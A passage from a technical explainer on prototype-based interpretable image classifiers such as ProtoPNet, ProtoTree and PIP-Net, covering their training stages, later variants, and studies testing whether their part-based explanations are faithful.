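$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda_1\, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2\, \text{Sep}$$

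Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The cluster cost is

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j:\, p_j \in P_{y_i}} \; \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $f(x_i)$ is the grid of feature vectors for image $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for its correct class. For each image, the formula finds the closest pair of a grid cell and a prototype of the correct class. This keeps each image close to at least one prototype of its own species. If an image were far from all of them, "this looks like that" would describe the decision poorly.

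The separation cost has the same form but uses the prototypes of all the other classes, and it has a minus sign:

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{j:\, p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \; \min_{z \in f(x_i)} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

Minimising the separation cost pushes every cell of a woodpecker photograph away from the prototypes of other species. This discourages prototypes that would match almost any bird, such as one for a plain black eye. For example, if the nearest woodpecker prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 and the nearest prototype of another species is at 0.6, the image adds 0.1 to the sum in the cluster cost and −0.6 to that in the separation cost. The weights in the paper's first version were $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ for images of this size, so the net penalty is $0.1 - 0.06 = 0.04$.

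Neither cost guarantees good prototypes. The cluster cost requires only one of the ten prototypes to be close to the image, so the others can be redundant. The separation cost does not reliably prevent prototypes from showing background, which several species may share. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the greenery around a downy woodpecker matched warbler and hummingbird prototypes that also consisted of greenery. They note that greenery weakly suggests a woodland bird but can lead to errors, because many species live in woods.

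This stage also depends heavily on its settings, and Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that this makes prototype networks hard to train. They found that ProtoPNet becomes much less sensitive to the settings when it compares vectors by angle instead of distance.

### Stage two: projection onto training patches

After the first stage, a prototype is a point in the feature space that need not correspond to any image. Projection replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of the same species:

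$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

$Z_j$ contains every cell of every training photograph of that species. Thirty photographs with 49 cells each provide 1,470 candidates. According to the instructions for Chen and colleagues' code, the search uses the original photographs, not the distorted copies, so each prototype comes from a real image.

A prototype must come from an image of its own species because it counts as evidence for that species. Otherwise, a prototype that raises the woodpecker score could be a patch from an image of a gull.

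Two prototypes can end up on the same patch, as happened with two prototypes of the common tern, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues regard this as harmless because the pair works exactly like a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. But a species may then have fewer than ten distinct prototypes, and a user who sees the same patch twice might mistake it for two independent pieces of evidence.

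### When projection leaves the prediction unchanged

Moving the prototypes changes the similarities and could therefore change the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that it does not for an image that the network classified correctly before projection, provided certain conditions hold. The conditions involve a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which controls how far the prototypes may move:

- For each prototype, the nearest cell in the image is the same before and after projection.
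- Each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its original distance to that cell. The limit is generally stricter for prototypes of the wrong classes.
- Every prototype of the correct class was originally within a distance of $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ of its nearest cell.
- All classes have the same number of prototypes, $m$, and each class score is the plain sum of the similarities to that class's own prototypes.

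Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and no other score rises by more than $\Delta$. The prediction therefore stays the same if the correct class was ahead by at least $2\Delta$.

With ten prototypes per class and $\delta = 0.5$, a prototype of the correct class may move by up to 22% of its distance to the nearest cell. For prototypes of other classes, the limit is 18% of that distance, minus 0.01. Before moving, all ten prototypes of the correct class must have a similarity of at least 1.1 to the image. $\Delta$ is 8.1, so the required lead is 16.2 points, and the red-bellied woodpecker's lead of 15.85 points would have been slightly too small. No value of $\delta$ brings the required lead below 13.9 points.

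The theorem thus covers only clear-cut cases, and many decisions between similar species are closer. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, Lincoln's sparrow scored only 7.9 points higher than Henslow's sparrow, and for a common tern the scores of two tern species were almost equal. The last condition also differs from actual training, in which the weights for other classes are −0.5, not zero, at the first projection. Still, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a prediction that doesn't meet them may well survive projection. In practice, the theorem implies that the first stage should leave each prototype very close to a real patch, so that projection hardly moves it.

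### Stage three: refitting the last layer

In the third stage, the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed and only the weights of the last layer change. The training minimises

$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda \sum_{c} \; \sum_{j:\, p_j \notin P_c} |w_{c,j}|$$

The second term penalises every weight that connects a prototype to a class other than its own, pushing these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Without the penalty, a large part of the woodpecker's score could depend on how little the bird resembles gulls, sparrows and terns. Such reasoning can be accurate, but it is hard to follow with 1,990 prototypes from other species. Elhadri and colleagues say the last layer's weights are constrained to be positive, but the original ProtoPNet has no such constraint, so some small negative weights may remain.

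Since the similarities are now fixed, this problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Refitting also recovers accuracy after projection without changing the prototypes. The final accuracy is close to that of an ordinary network with the same backbone.

The stages can be repeated. Carmichael and colleagues report that the original code refits the last layer five times, each time for 20 passes through the data. The last projection has to come after all changes to the backbone, because a later change would give the training patch a new feature vector, and the stored prototype would no longer match it.

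### How the displayed patch is cut out

The calculation up to this point involves only vectors, so the network needs a further procedure to show a user which part of the woodpecker matched. It starts from the 7 by 7 similarity map of one prototype:

1. Enlarge the map to 224 by 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the 49 values.
2. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map, the value that only 5% of the pixels exceed.
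3. Draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels above this value.

Applying the same procedure to the training photograph that a prototype comes from produces the picture of the prototype. The user then sees two rectangles side by side, one from the new photograph and one from the training photograph.

The enlarged map shows how similar each cell is to one prototype. It looks like a CAM heatmap, but a CAM heatmap shows how much each cell contributed to a class score. In the prototype network, only the highest of the 49 similarity values affects the score, although the map shows all of them.

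The threshold is relative, so the rectangle doesn't show how good the match is. The procedure draws a rectangle around the top 5% of pixels even when the best similarity is only 0.1. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2,500 pixels, enough to fill a 50 by 50 square. If two distant cells have almost equal similarities, the rectangle encloses both and everything between them, although the score uses only one.

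### What is exact and what is only drawn

The parts of the explanation differ in how directly they follow from the network's calculation:

| Part of the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Similarities, weights, points and totals | Exact: the network computes the class score from them |
| Training photograph and grid cell of each prototype | Exact after the last projection |
| Smooth heatmap | Drawn: an enlargement of 49 values |
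| Rectangle around the matching part | Drawn: depends on the enlargement and the 95% threshold |
| Names such as "head" and "wing" | A person's interpretation of the rectangles |

Changing any similarity or weight on the scoring sheet would change the class score, but the pictures do not affect it. Drawing the rectangle around the top 1% of pixels or the top 20% would give the same scores.

The drawing relies on the same assumption as CAM, that each cell represents the pixels at its position. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the original paper does not justify this assumption. In most of the backbones used for prototype networks, each cell can depend on every pixel of the photograph, and even in VGG-19 it can depend on about 70% of them on average. The rectangle therefore may not contain the pixels that produced the match.

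Even a correctly placed rectangle can be ambiguous. Elhadri and colleagues show ProtoPNet prototypes from a model that distinguishes cheaper from more expensive neighbourhoods. Each rectangle covers several elements of the scene, so a viewer can't tell which one the model used and may pick the one that fits their expectations. The woodpecker's 7.669 points for "head" have the same limitation, because the network computed that exact score without identifying anything as a head.

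## How have later prototype networks changed the design?

ProtoPNet gives every bird species ten prototypes of its own, even where species look alike. The prothonotary warbler and the Wilson's warbler are both mostly yellow, so the network stores yellow feathers separately for each, and the separation cost pushes the copies apart. The number of prototypes grows with the number of classes, and most of ProtoPNet's early successors tried to reduce it.

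### Sharing prototypes between classes

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, remove duplicates after training. They train an ordinary ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and then merge those with the same meaning. Distance in feature space is a poor guide to meaning here, because training has pushed similar parts of different species apart. ProtoPShare instead compares how two prototypes $p$ and $p'$ respond to all the training photographs:

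$$\text{sim}(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sum_x \big(g_p(x) - g_{p'}(x)\big)^2}$$

As in ProtoPNet, $g_p(x)$ is the prototype's highest similarity to any cell of photograph $x$. If one prototype scores 4.0, 0.5 and 3.0 on three photographs and another scores 3.8, 0.6 and 3.1, the squared differences add up to 0.06 and the similarity between the two prototypes is about 17. At each step, the method takes the most similar pairs of prototypes, deletes one from each pair, lets the deleted prototype's species use the other, and refits the last layer. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species became a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

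With ResNet-34, merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 gave higher accuracy than training with 400 from the start. Even merging random pairs worked surprisingly well until half the prototypes were gone, which suggests many were redundant. Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove, much as Chen and colleagues did for projection, that merging leaves clear-cut predictions unchanged. But their theorem requires merged prototypes to lie close together in feature space, so it does not cover the distant pairs that the method was designed to find.

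ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, learns the sharing during training. For CUB it has a pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has up to ten slots to fill from the pool. A slot starts as a nearly even mixture of all 202 prototypes. Training gradually turns it into a choice of one, using a formula called Gumbel-Softmax:

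$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((q_i + \eta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((q_m + \eta_m)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the share of prototype $i$ in the slot, $q_i$ is a learned preference, $\eta_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Without noise, if a slot has only two candidates, with preferences of 1.0 and 0.5, their shares are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 1, and 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1. Because the shares change smoothly, gradient descent can learn which species use which prototype. A penalty discourages a species from filling two slots with the same prototype.

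ProtoPool also changes how the similarity score is computed. In ProtoPNet, a prototype of plain greenery can score highly because it matches most of the photograph. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity over all cells from the maximum, so a prototype scores highly only if it matches a small area. In one example, a prototype of black and white striped wings had a maximum similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, which gives a score of 5.58.

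### A decision tree of prototypes

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, reduce the number of prototypes a user has to inspect for one photograph. Their ProtoTree is a binary decision tree with one prototype at each branching point. The photograph goes right if the prototype is present and left if it is absent. During training it goes both ways, with a weight for the right-hand branch of

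$$p_{\text{right}} = \exp\big(-\lVert z^* - p \rVert\big)$$

where $z^*$ is the cell closest to the prototype $p$. The left-hand branch gets the rest. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and its weight in the prediction is the product of the weights along its path.

One path in a tree trained on CUB identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. If the closest cells are at distances of 0.05, 0.1 and 2.3 from these three prototypes, the photograph goes right at the first two with weights of 0.95 and 0.90, and left at the eye stripe with a weight of $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. The product of these weights is 0.77, so this leaf supplies 77% of the prediction. The network can give a simpler explanation by using only the leaf with the largest weight. This gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test photographs, using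 about eight decisions per photograph.

A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves either strongly favour one species or give all species nearly equal probabilities. Nauta and colleagues remove the leaves with nearly equal probabilities and the branches that lead only to them, which reduces the number of prototypes to about 202.

The tree can also expose faults. The path for a white-breasted nuthatch included a prototype of sky, and another tree used a green leaf to distinguish gray catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs mostly had sky or water around them. Prototypes near the root were often hard to interpret, since a single patch there has to divide a large group of species. The ProtoPool paper also objects that a path may consist mostly of absent features. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings could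 be a sparrow or one of many other species.

### A short score sheet that can abstain

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, return to adding up points but make most of the weights zero. PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. Each feature map of the backbone serves as a prototype, and a softmax makes the maps compete at every cell, so that each cell belongs mainly to one prototype. The highest value in a map is the prototype's presence score $p_d$, between 0 and 1, and the class score is

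$$S_c = \sum_d w_{c,d}\, p_d, \qquad w_{c,d} \ge 0$$

Since no weight is negative, a missing part cannot count as evidence for a species. Training passes the scores through a logarithm that dampens large values, so shrinking the weights of irrelevant prototypes lowers the loss more than enlarging the other weights does. Over 99% of the weights end up at zero. On CUB, a typical photograph contains about ten prototypes, about four of which count towards the predicted species.

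PIP-Net can also decline to classify an image. Suppose the albatross has a weight of 6 for a hooked beak and 4 for a long wing. A photograph with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets $5.4 + 3.2 = 8.6$ points. A photograph of a car contains neither part, so the albatross and every other species should score close to zero, and the network can abstain. Class probabilities would not show this, because they always add up to one. Nauta and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of the bird photographs, and the network then wrongly accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of photographs of cats and dogs. However, PIP-Net cannot count parts, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in how often a part occurs.

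### Prototypes whose meaning is unclear

Reducing the number of prototypes can make each one harder to understand. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree train images of the same class to match the same prototypes, so they may learn a single prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog, where a person would expect one for each. The classification would be correct, but a user who saw only a patch of sun would not realize that the prototype also responds to dogs.

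PIP-Net counters this with a first round of training that ignores the classes. The network receives two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different colours, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. A second loss term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of photographs. Without it, the network could make corresponding patches match by assigning every patch to one prototype.

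Nauta and colleagues measured the effect by taking the ten photographs that best matched each CUB prototype and checking how often the matching patches contained the same body part, which they call purity. The table compares purity with explanation size.

| Design | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes for one prediction | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
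| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 731 | 12 | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 10 | 0.92 |

Among the older designs, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity. PIP-Net has short explanations and high purity, but much of its lead depends on the backbone. It does far better with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, than with ResNet-50. Purity is also an imperfect measure of meaning. A prototype for anything bright blue is easy to understand but has low purity because it matches different body parts.

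Showing several patches for each prototype makes such patterns easier to spot. PIP-Net shows ten. Elhadri and colleagues describe a variant of ProtoPool that shows a group of patches. In a brown thrasher example, the groups clarified prototypes that had been ambiguous as single patches. The user still has to guess what the patches have in common. If all ten show red, round heads, either the colour or the shape could explain the match.

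*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape within the network. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale and computes, for each prototype, a map of how well the shape and texture match. The other computes a map of how well the colour matches. It receives a version of the photograph shrunk to one coloured pixel per cell of the map and processes each pixel separately, so it has no access to shape. The network multiplies the two maps cell by cell and takes the maximum. If a head matches a prototype with 0.9 for shape and texture but only 0.2 for colour, the result is 0.18, and the user can see from the two separate scores that the colour was wrong. A matching colour elsewhere in the photograph, such as on a flower, does not raise the score for the head, because both matches have to occur in the same cell.

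LucidPPN also gives its prototypes a fixed order, so the first prototype of every species might be the head and the second the belly. This requires another network, PDiscoNet, which divides the training photographs into parts using only the class labels. LucidPPN does not separate colour completely, since a greyscale image still shows which feathers are light and which are dark. It also combines shape and texture in one number.

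### Prototypes for vision transformers

A prototype network built on a vision transformer can compare its prototypes with patch tokens instead of the cells of a feature map. ProtoPFormer (2022) uses global prototypes, which represent the whole object, and local prototypes, which represent its parts. The global prototypes help keep the local ones on the object instead of the background. In ProtoViT (2024), each prototype consists of several small patches that can shift relative to each other, so it can still match a wing in a different pose.

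According to a comparison in *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), ProtoViT's prototypes, unlike ProtoPFormer's, correspond to real training patches. Both designs require retraining the backbone. In both, a patch token may still match a prototype partly because attention has mixed in information from elsewhere in the image.

### Starting from a pretrained vision model

Several recent designs use large vision transformers trained without labels, such as the DINO family. The patch tokens of these models already distinguish object parts quite well, so a prototype network may only need to group them.

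Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, find the groups by clustering. They remove background patches and divide each species' remaining patches among its prototypes, maximising total similarity while giving every prototype about the same number. With 300 patches and five prototypes, each prototype gets about 60. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its patches. This prevents a common fault of earlier designs, in which several prototypes matched the wing and none matched the legs or tail. Equal shares are a compromise, though, because a wing covers more patches than a beak.

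Next, Zhu and colleagues keep the prototypes fixed and adapt the features to them. They leave the original transformer layers unchanged and insert new ones, which at first pass their input through unaltered. They then train only these new layers and the prototypes' weights. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) object in *ProtoSSL* that the prototypes are averages and that the method never projects them onto real training patches. A user can look up the training patch nearest to a prototype, but the network still compares the photograph with the average.

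ProtoQuant leaves the backbone frozen. Janusz and colleagues learn a codebook, a list of feature vectors shared by all classes, usually with ten times as many entries as there are classes. Training assigns every cell's feature vector to the most similar entry and moves the entry towards it. This is called quantisation, because a limited set of entries stands for all possible feature vectors. A sparse score sheet like PIP-Net's then replaces the original final layer. The method works with both convolutional networks and transformers, and users can switch off a misleading entry without retraining the network. Janusz and colleagues consider the entries grounded in the training data, but these too are learned vectors, not copies of particular patches.

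*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a photograph with at most 16 of 1,024 prototypes and assigning each location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how each part looks in the photograph, such as which type of wheel a car has, so the network does not need a prototype for every type. Because a small transformer combines the prototypes and codes before classification, the user knows what information the classifier received but cannot add up the contributions as on ProtoPNet's scoring sheet.

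### Simpler training, more varied prototypes and fewer labels

Other designs from 2026 do without a large pretrained vision model. ProtoPNet has to learn the features and the prototypes at the same time, so each is a moving target for the other. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, avoid this by fixing the prototypes before training. Each species gets its own few axes in the output space, all at right angles to each other, and the prototypes are these axes. A convolutional network learns to produce one map per axis. The maps compete at each cell, as in PIP-Net, and the maximum of each map becomes one entry of a vector $z$, which the network scales to length 1. The class score is

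$$S_c = -\lVert z - a_c \rVert, \qquad a_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{c,j}$$

where $p_{c,1}, \dots, p_{c,m}$ are the $m$ axes of class $c$. With three axes, a photograph with equal evidence on all three and none elsewhere gets the highest possible score, 0. If all the evidence is on one axis, the score is −0.92. The network therefore has a reason to find several parts of the bird instead of relying on one. OPAL trains in a single stage and needs no cluster or separation cost. In exchange, it gives up the stored example. An explanation shows which regions of the photograph activated the species' axes, but no training patch that they resemble.

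*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) addresses duplicate prototypes within a class. In one ProtoPNet, six of a species' ten prototypes showed nearly the same wing pattern. Their network, DAPL, places an attention layer with ten heads between a convolutional backbone and the prototypes. It compares the first head's output only with the first prototype of each species, the second head's only with the second, and so on. An added loss term pushes the heads towards different patterns.

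Lin and Wright measured diversity on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both overlapping prototypes and an uneven spread over the bird's parts. The score rose from 0.152 for ProtoPNet to 0.277 for DAPL, and to 0.427 when they also used outlines of the birds to penalise matches in the background. The outlines thus accounted for more than half of the total gain, and the attention heads and added loss term accounted for the rest.

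ProtoSSL reduces the need for labels. Song and colleagues first train a network on unlabelled heart recordings so that two recordings from the same patient activate its prototypes in similar patterns. This produces a bank of prototypes that they can reuse for several tasks. For each new task, an assignment algorithm selects the best prototypes for each label, and the method projects them onto real examples with that label. On six sets of heart recordings, ProtoSSL did better than prototype networks trained with labels when labelled examples were scarce, even when there were only 256. Song and colleagues also tested it on audio, but not on photographs.

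### Prototypes added after training

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, add prototypes to a finished classifier without changing any of its predictions. Like CAM, their method multiplies each cell's features by the class's output weights, but it first splits the vector $v$ of these weights into parts:

$$v = \tilde{p}_1 + \tilde{p}_2 + \dots + \tilde{p}_k$$

They find the parts in three steps:

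1. Collect the feature vectors of all training images of the class, and approximate them as sums of a few non-negative patterns. Since patterns can only add and never cancel, they tend to correspond to parts such as a head or a wing.
2. Scale the patterns so that their sum is as close as possible to $v$.
3. Divide the remaining difference among the patterns, changing their heatmaps as little as possible.

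Suppose $v = (3, 1, 2)$ and the method splits it into a head prototype $(2.3, 0, 1.2)$ and a wing prototype $(0.7, 1, 0.8)$. A cell with features $(1, 2, 0)$ adds 5 to the total before averaging. The head prototype contributes 2.3 of this and the wing prototype contributes 2.7. The parts always add up to the original score, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

By the definitions used here, this method is post hoc, because the classifier was trained without prototypes and computes its answer from $v$ alone. It still gives the user an exact breakdown of the score by part, as a prototype network does. But any other vectors that add up to $v$ would give the same predictions, so the exact sum is not evidence that the network treats heads and wings as separate parts. ProtoQuant also starts from an already trained network, but its new final layer computes the answer from the prototypes.

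EPIC, another post-hoc method, uses a reversible transformation to rearrange the channels of a trained network so that they are easier to interpret. It also leaves the predictions unchanged. Carretero and colleagues point out that both methods can reveal only parts the network has already learned to distinguish.

### What remains unsolved

In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues identify the number and quality of prototypes as the main problem of the field. Pooling, merging, trees and sparse weights all reduce duplicates, but none determines the right number. A small set is easier to inspect, while a larger one gives the network room for prototypes with a clear meaning. PIP-Net and ProtoQuant can discard unneeded prototypes, but someone still has to choose the maximum number and how strongly to favour short explanations.

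The quality of prototypes is harder to fix because it depends on what people recognise. In one ProtoTree example, the network gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. In medical images, prototype networks often learn many irrelevant prototypes and few that are both pure and distinct. Some researchers let people remove prototypes of the background, or retrain the network on people's ratings of its prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues note that both approaches work only if each prototype represents a single concept, because people can't sensibly accept or reject a prototype that represents both a wing and the branch behind it.

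## Are the explanations of prototype networks true?

An explanation from a prototype network contains two claims. The first, that the class score is a weighted sum of similarities, is true by construction. ProtoPNet's design does not guarantee the second, that each similarity comes from the displayed patch and reflects what a person sees there.

The exact sum is also harder to use than a short scoring sheet suggests. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet on CUB and found that, on average, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes had a similarity more than a tenth of the highest one in the photograph. Their training settings differed from the original and gave lower accuracy, so the number may be different for the original model.

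### Similar to the network, similar to a person

A prototype network matches a patch to a prototype if their feature vectors are close. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that users can understand such a match only if patches have close feature vectors exactly when they look alike to a person. They found patches that look different but have close feature vectors, and patches that look alike but do not.

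In the first experiment, the researchers took CUB photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one example, the head prototype moved to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than on the head. People could not see the noise, and the network still named the right species. The researchers could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone, and in 93% with ResNet-34. Noise like this does not arise by accident, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

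The second experiment is closer to everyday conditions, since training data from different sources may be compressed differently. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make image files smaller, but a compressed bird looks almost the same to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 alone. When they gave the trained networks uncompressed photographs of the first 100 species, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest. With three backbones, accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set, but only 45% to 50% on the original test photographs. The networks had evidently learned to recognise species partly by traces of compression, although their explanations pointed to parts of birds.

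Both problems have partial remedies. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the crafted noise to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Compressing random training photographs of all species made the similarities steadier and left accuracy on uncompressed photographs at 76% to 78%, close to that of ordinary training. However, this helps only if someone suspects compression beforehand.

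People can also misread a prototype when nobody has tampered with the data. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measure which visual characteristics a match depends on. They make five altered copies of a photograph, each with a different hue or with weaker saturation, contrast, shape or texture. The importance of a characteristic is the fall in similarity at the same location:

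$$\phi = g - \hat{g}$$

Here $g$ is the prototype's similarity to the original photograph and $\hat{g}$ is its similarity to the altered one. If changing the hue lowers the similarity from 4.0 to 2.5, hue has an importance of 1.5. Averaging this importance over the training photographs, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives the importance of hue to the prototype as a whole.

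One prototype seemed to show webbed feet, but its similarity depended mainly on hue and hardly on shape. The photographs of other species that matched it best confirmed that it stood for red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye but responded to light and dark stripes around an eye of any colour. The five alterations overlap somewhat, since smoothing away texture can also soften a shape. They also cover only characteristics the researchers thought of, which do not include traces of compression.

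Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of a ProtoViT bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. With CaiT, a small vision transformer, as the backbone, accuracy on CUB fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. With the smallest of the three backbones, it fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. The new explanations matched a bird's eye with a car's headlight, although the class scores were still calculated exactly from the prototype similarities.

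High accuracy is therefore not evidence that people can understand the prototypes. But the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary bird prototypes are equally meaningless, because the researchers chose car patches with feature vectors close to those of the original prototypes.

### Evidence from outside the rectangle

A match can also mislead about where the evidence is, since a single grid cell can depend on pixels far outside ProtoPNet's rectangle. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the rectangle can affect a prototype's similarity. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a rectangle around the top 10% of pixels. They then altered only the pixels outside the rectangle to lower that prototype's similarity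 as much as possible. If the similarity depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, it would not change.

Their main measure is the average relative fall in similarity, where $\bar{x}$ is the altered photograph:

$$\text{PAC} = \text{mean of } \frac{g(x) - g(\bar{x})}{g(x)}$$

If the similarity falls from 4.0 to 3.0, the drop is 25%. A second measure is how far the rectangle moves. It is 0% if the old and new rectangles coincide and 100% if they do not overlap. The table shows results with a ResNet-34 backbone.

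| Network | Fall in similarity | Shift of rectangle | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained to compensate | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

TesNet, a relative of ProtoPNet, projects feature vectors onto its prototypes instead of measuring distances. Sacha and colleagues think the projection explains why TesNet's similarity fell only slightly, because removing its special loss terms made little difference. In ProtoTree, similarity fell by only 6.5% but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, so small changes in similarity can alter many decisions.

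These figures come from alterations designed to do as much damage as possible. They show how strongly the surroundings can influence a match, which may be more than they usually do. Even then, ProtoPNet kept about three quarters of its similarity on average.

The last row of the table shows the effect of two changes to training. First, the network processes each training photograph twice, once whole and once with everything outside a prototype's most active area blanked out. An added loss term penalises differences between the two similarity maps:

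$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert$$

Second, the researchers covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. This alone reduced the fall in similarity from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The two changes together reduced the fall to 1.7% and left accuracy unchanged, but the second pass made training take about 40% longer. The improvement was smaller for ProtoPool, whose similarity still fell by 8.4%.

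Another approach leaves the network unchanged and improves the visualization of its prototypes. Prototypical relevance propagation sends a prototype's similarity score back through the backbone to the pixels, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does with a class score. It explains a single step post hoc, in a network whose later steps are interpretable by design. Schlinge and colleagues tested it by adding noise outside the highlighted area and checking whether the similarities and their locations changed.

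The maps were most reliable for PIP-Net, whose prototypes overlap least. They were less reliable for ProtoPNet, whose prototypes depended on larger areas than the maps showed, and even less reliable for ProtoPool.

### Encoding each region without the others

The problem may be bigger in vision transformers, because attention mixes information from the whole photograph into every patch token. This causes leakage, in which the explanation credits one region with evidence that came from others.

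Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested for leakage with an isolation audit. They separately encoded each region that a classifier's explanation refers to. For each region, they removed all other patches from the sequence, so the transformer processed only the region's own patch tokens, the class token and a few other tokens that do not represent patches. The classifier computed its class scores from these isolated regions. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

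The table shows accuracy on CUB. The first three networks use the small CaiT backbone, and the others use a base-size vision transformer. PDiscoFormer, a relative of PDiscoNet, classifies a bird from parts that it finds without annotations. SOP already encodes groups of features separately.

| Classifier | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
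| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The second column alone does not prove that leakage caused the loss of accuracy. These networks were not trained on images of a lone beak or wing, so some of the loss may be due to unfamiliar input, as in deletion tests. The retrained column helps to separate the two causes. PDiscoFormer regained almost all its accuracy, so its parts contain enough information to identify the species almost as accurately as before, even though the original network did worse when given only those parts. ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer stayed about 29 and 41 percentage points below their original accuracy. Either their regions contain too little information, or retraining the last layers was not enough to extract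 it.

ProtoViT's drop to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, depends partly on the choice of regions. Its prototypes match only a few small patches at a time. With larger bird parts as regions, its isolated accuracy was 44.8%, still far below 82.5%. Some networks did worse in the audit on other datasets. On photographs of cars, the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' network fell from 94.2% to 1.9%, and retraining raised it only to 21.9%.

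The ProtoPNet in this audit has a transformer backbone, so its result does not apply directly to the original convolutional version.

### Two formulas for leakage

Tomczyk and colleagues also measured leakage by altering pixels while leaving the classifier whole. For each region $n$, let $e_n$ be the evidence that the classifier credits to it in the whole photograph, $a_n$ the evidence when only that region is visible, and $b_n$ the evidence when everything except that region is visible. The first formula measures how much a region's evidence changes when the other regions disappear, and the second how much remains when the region itself disappears:

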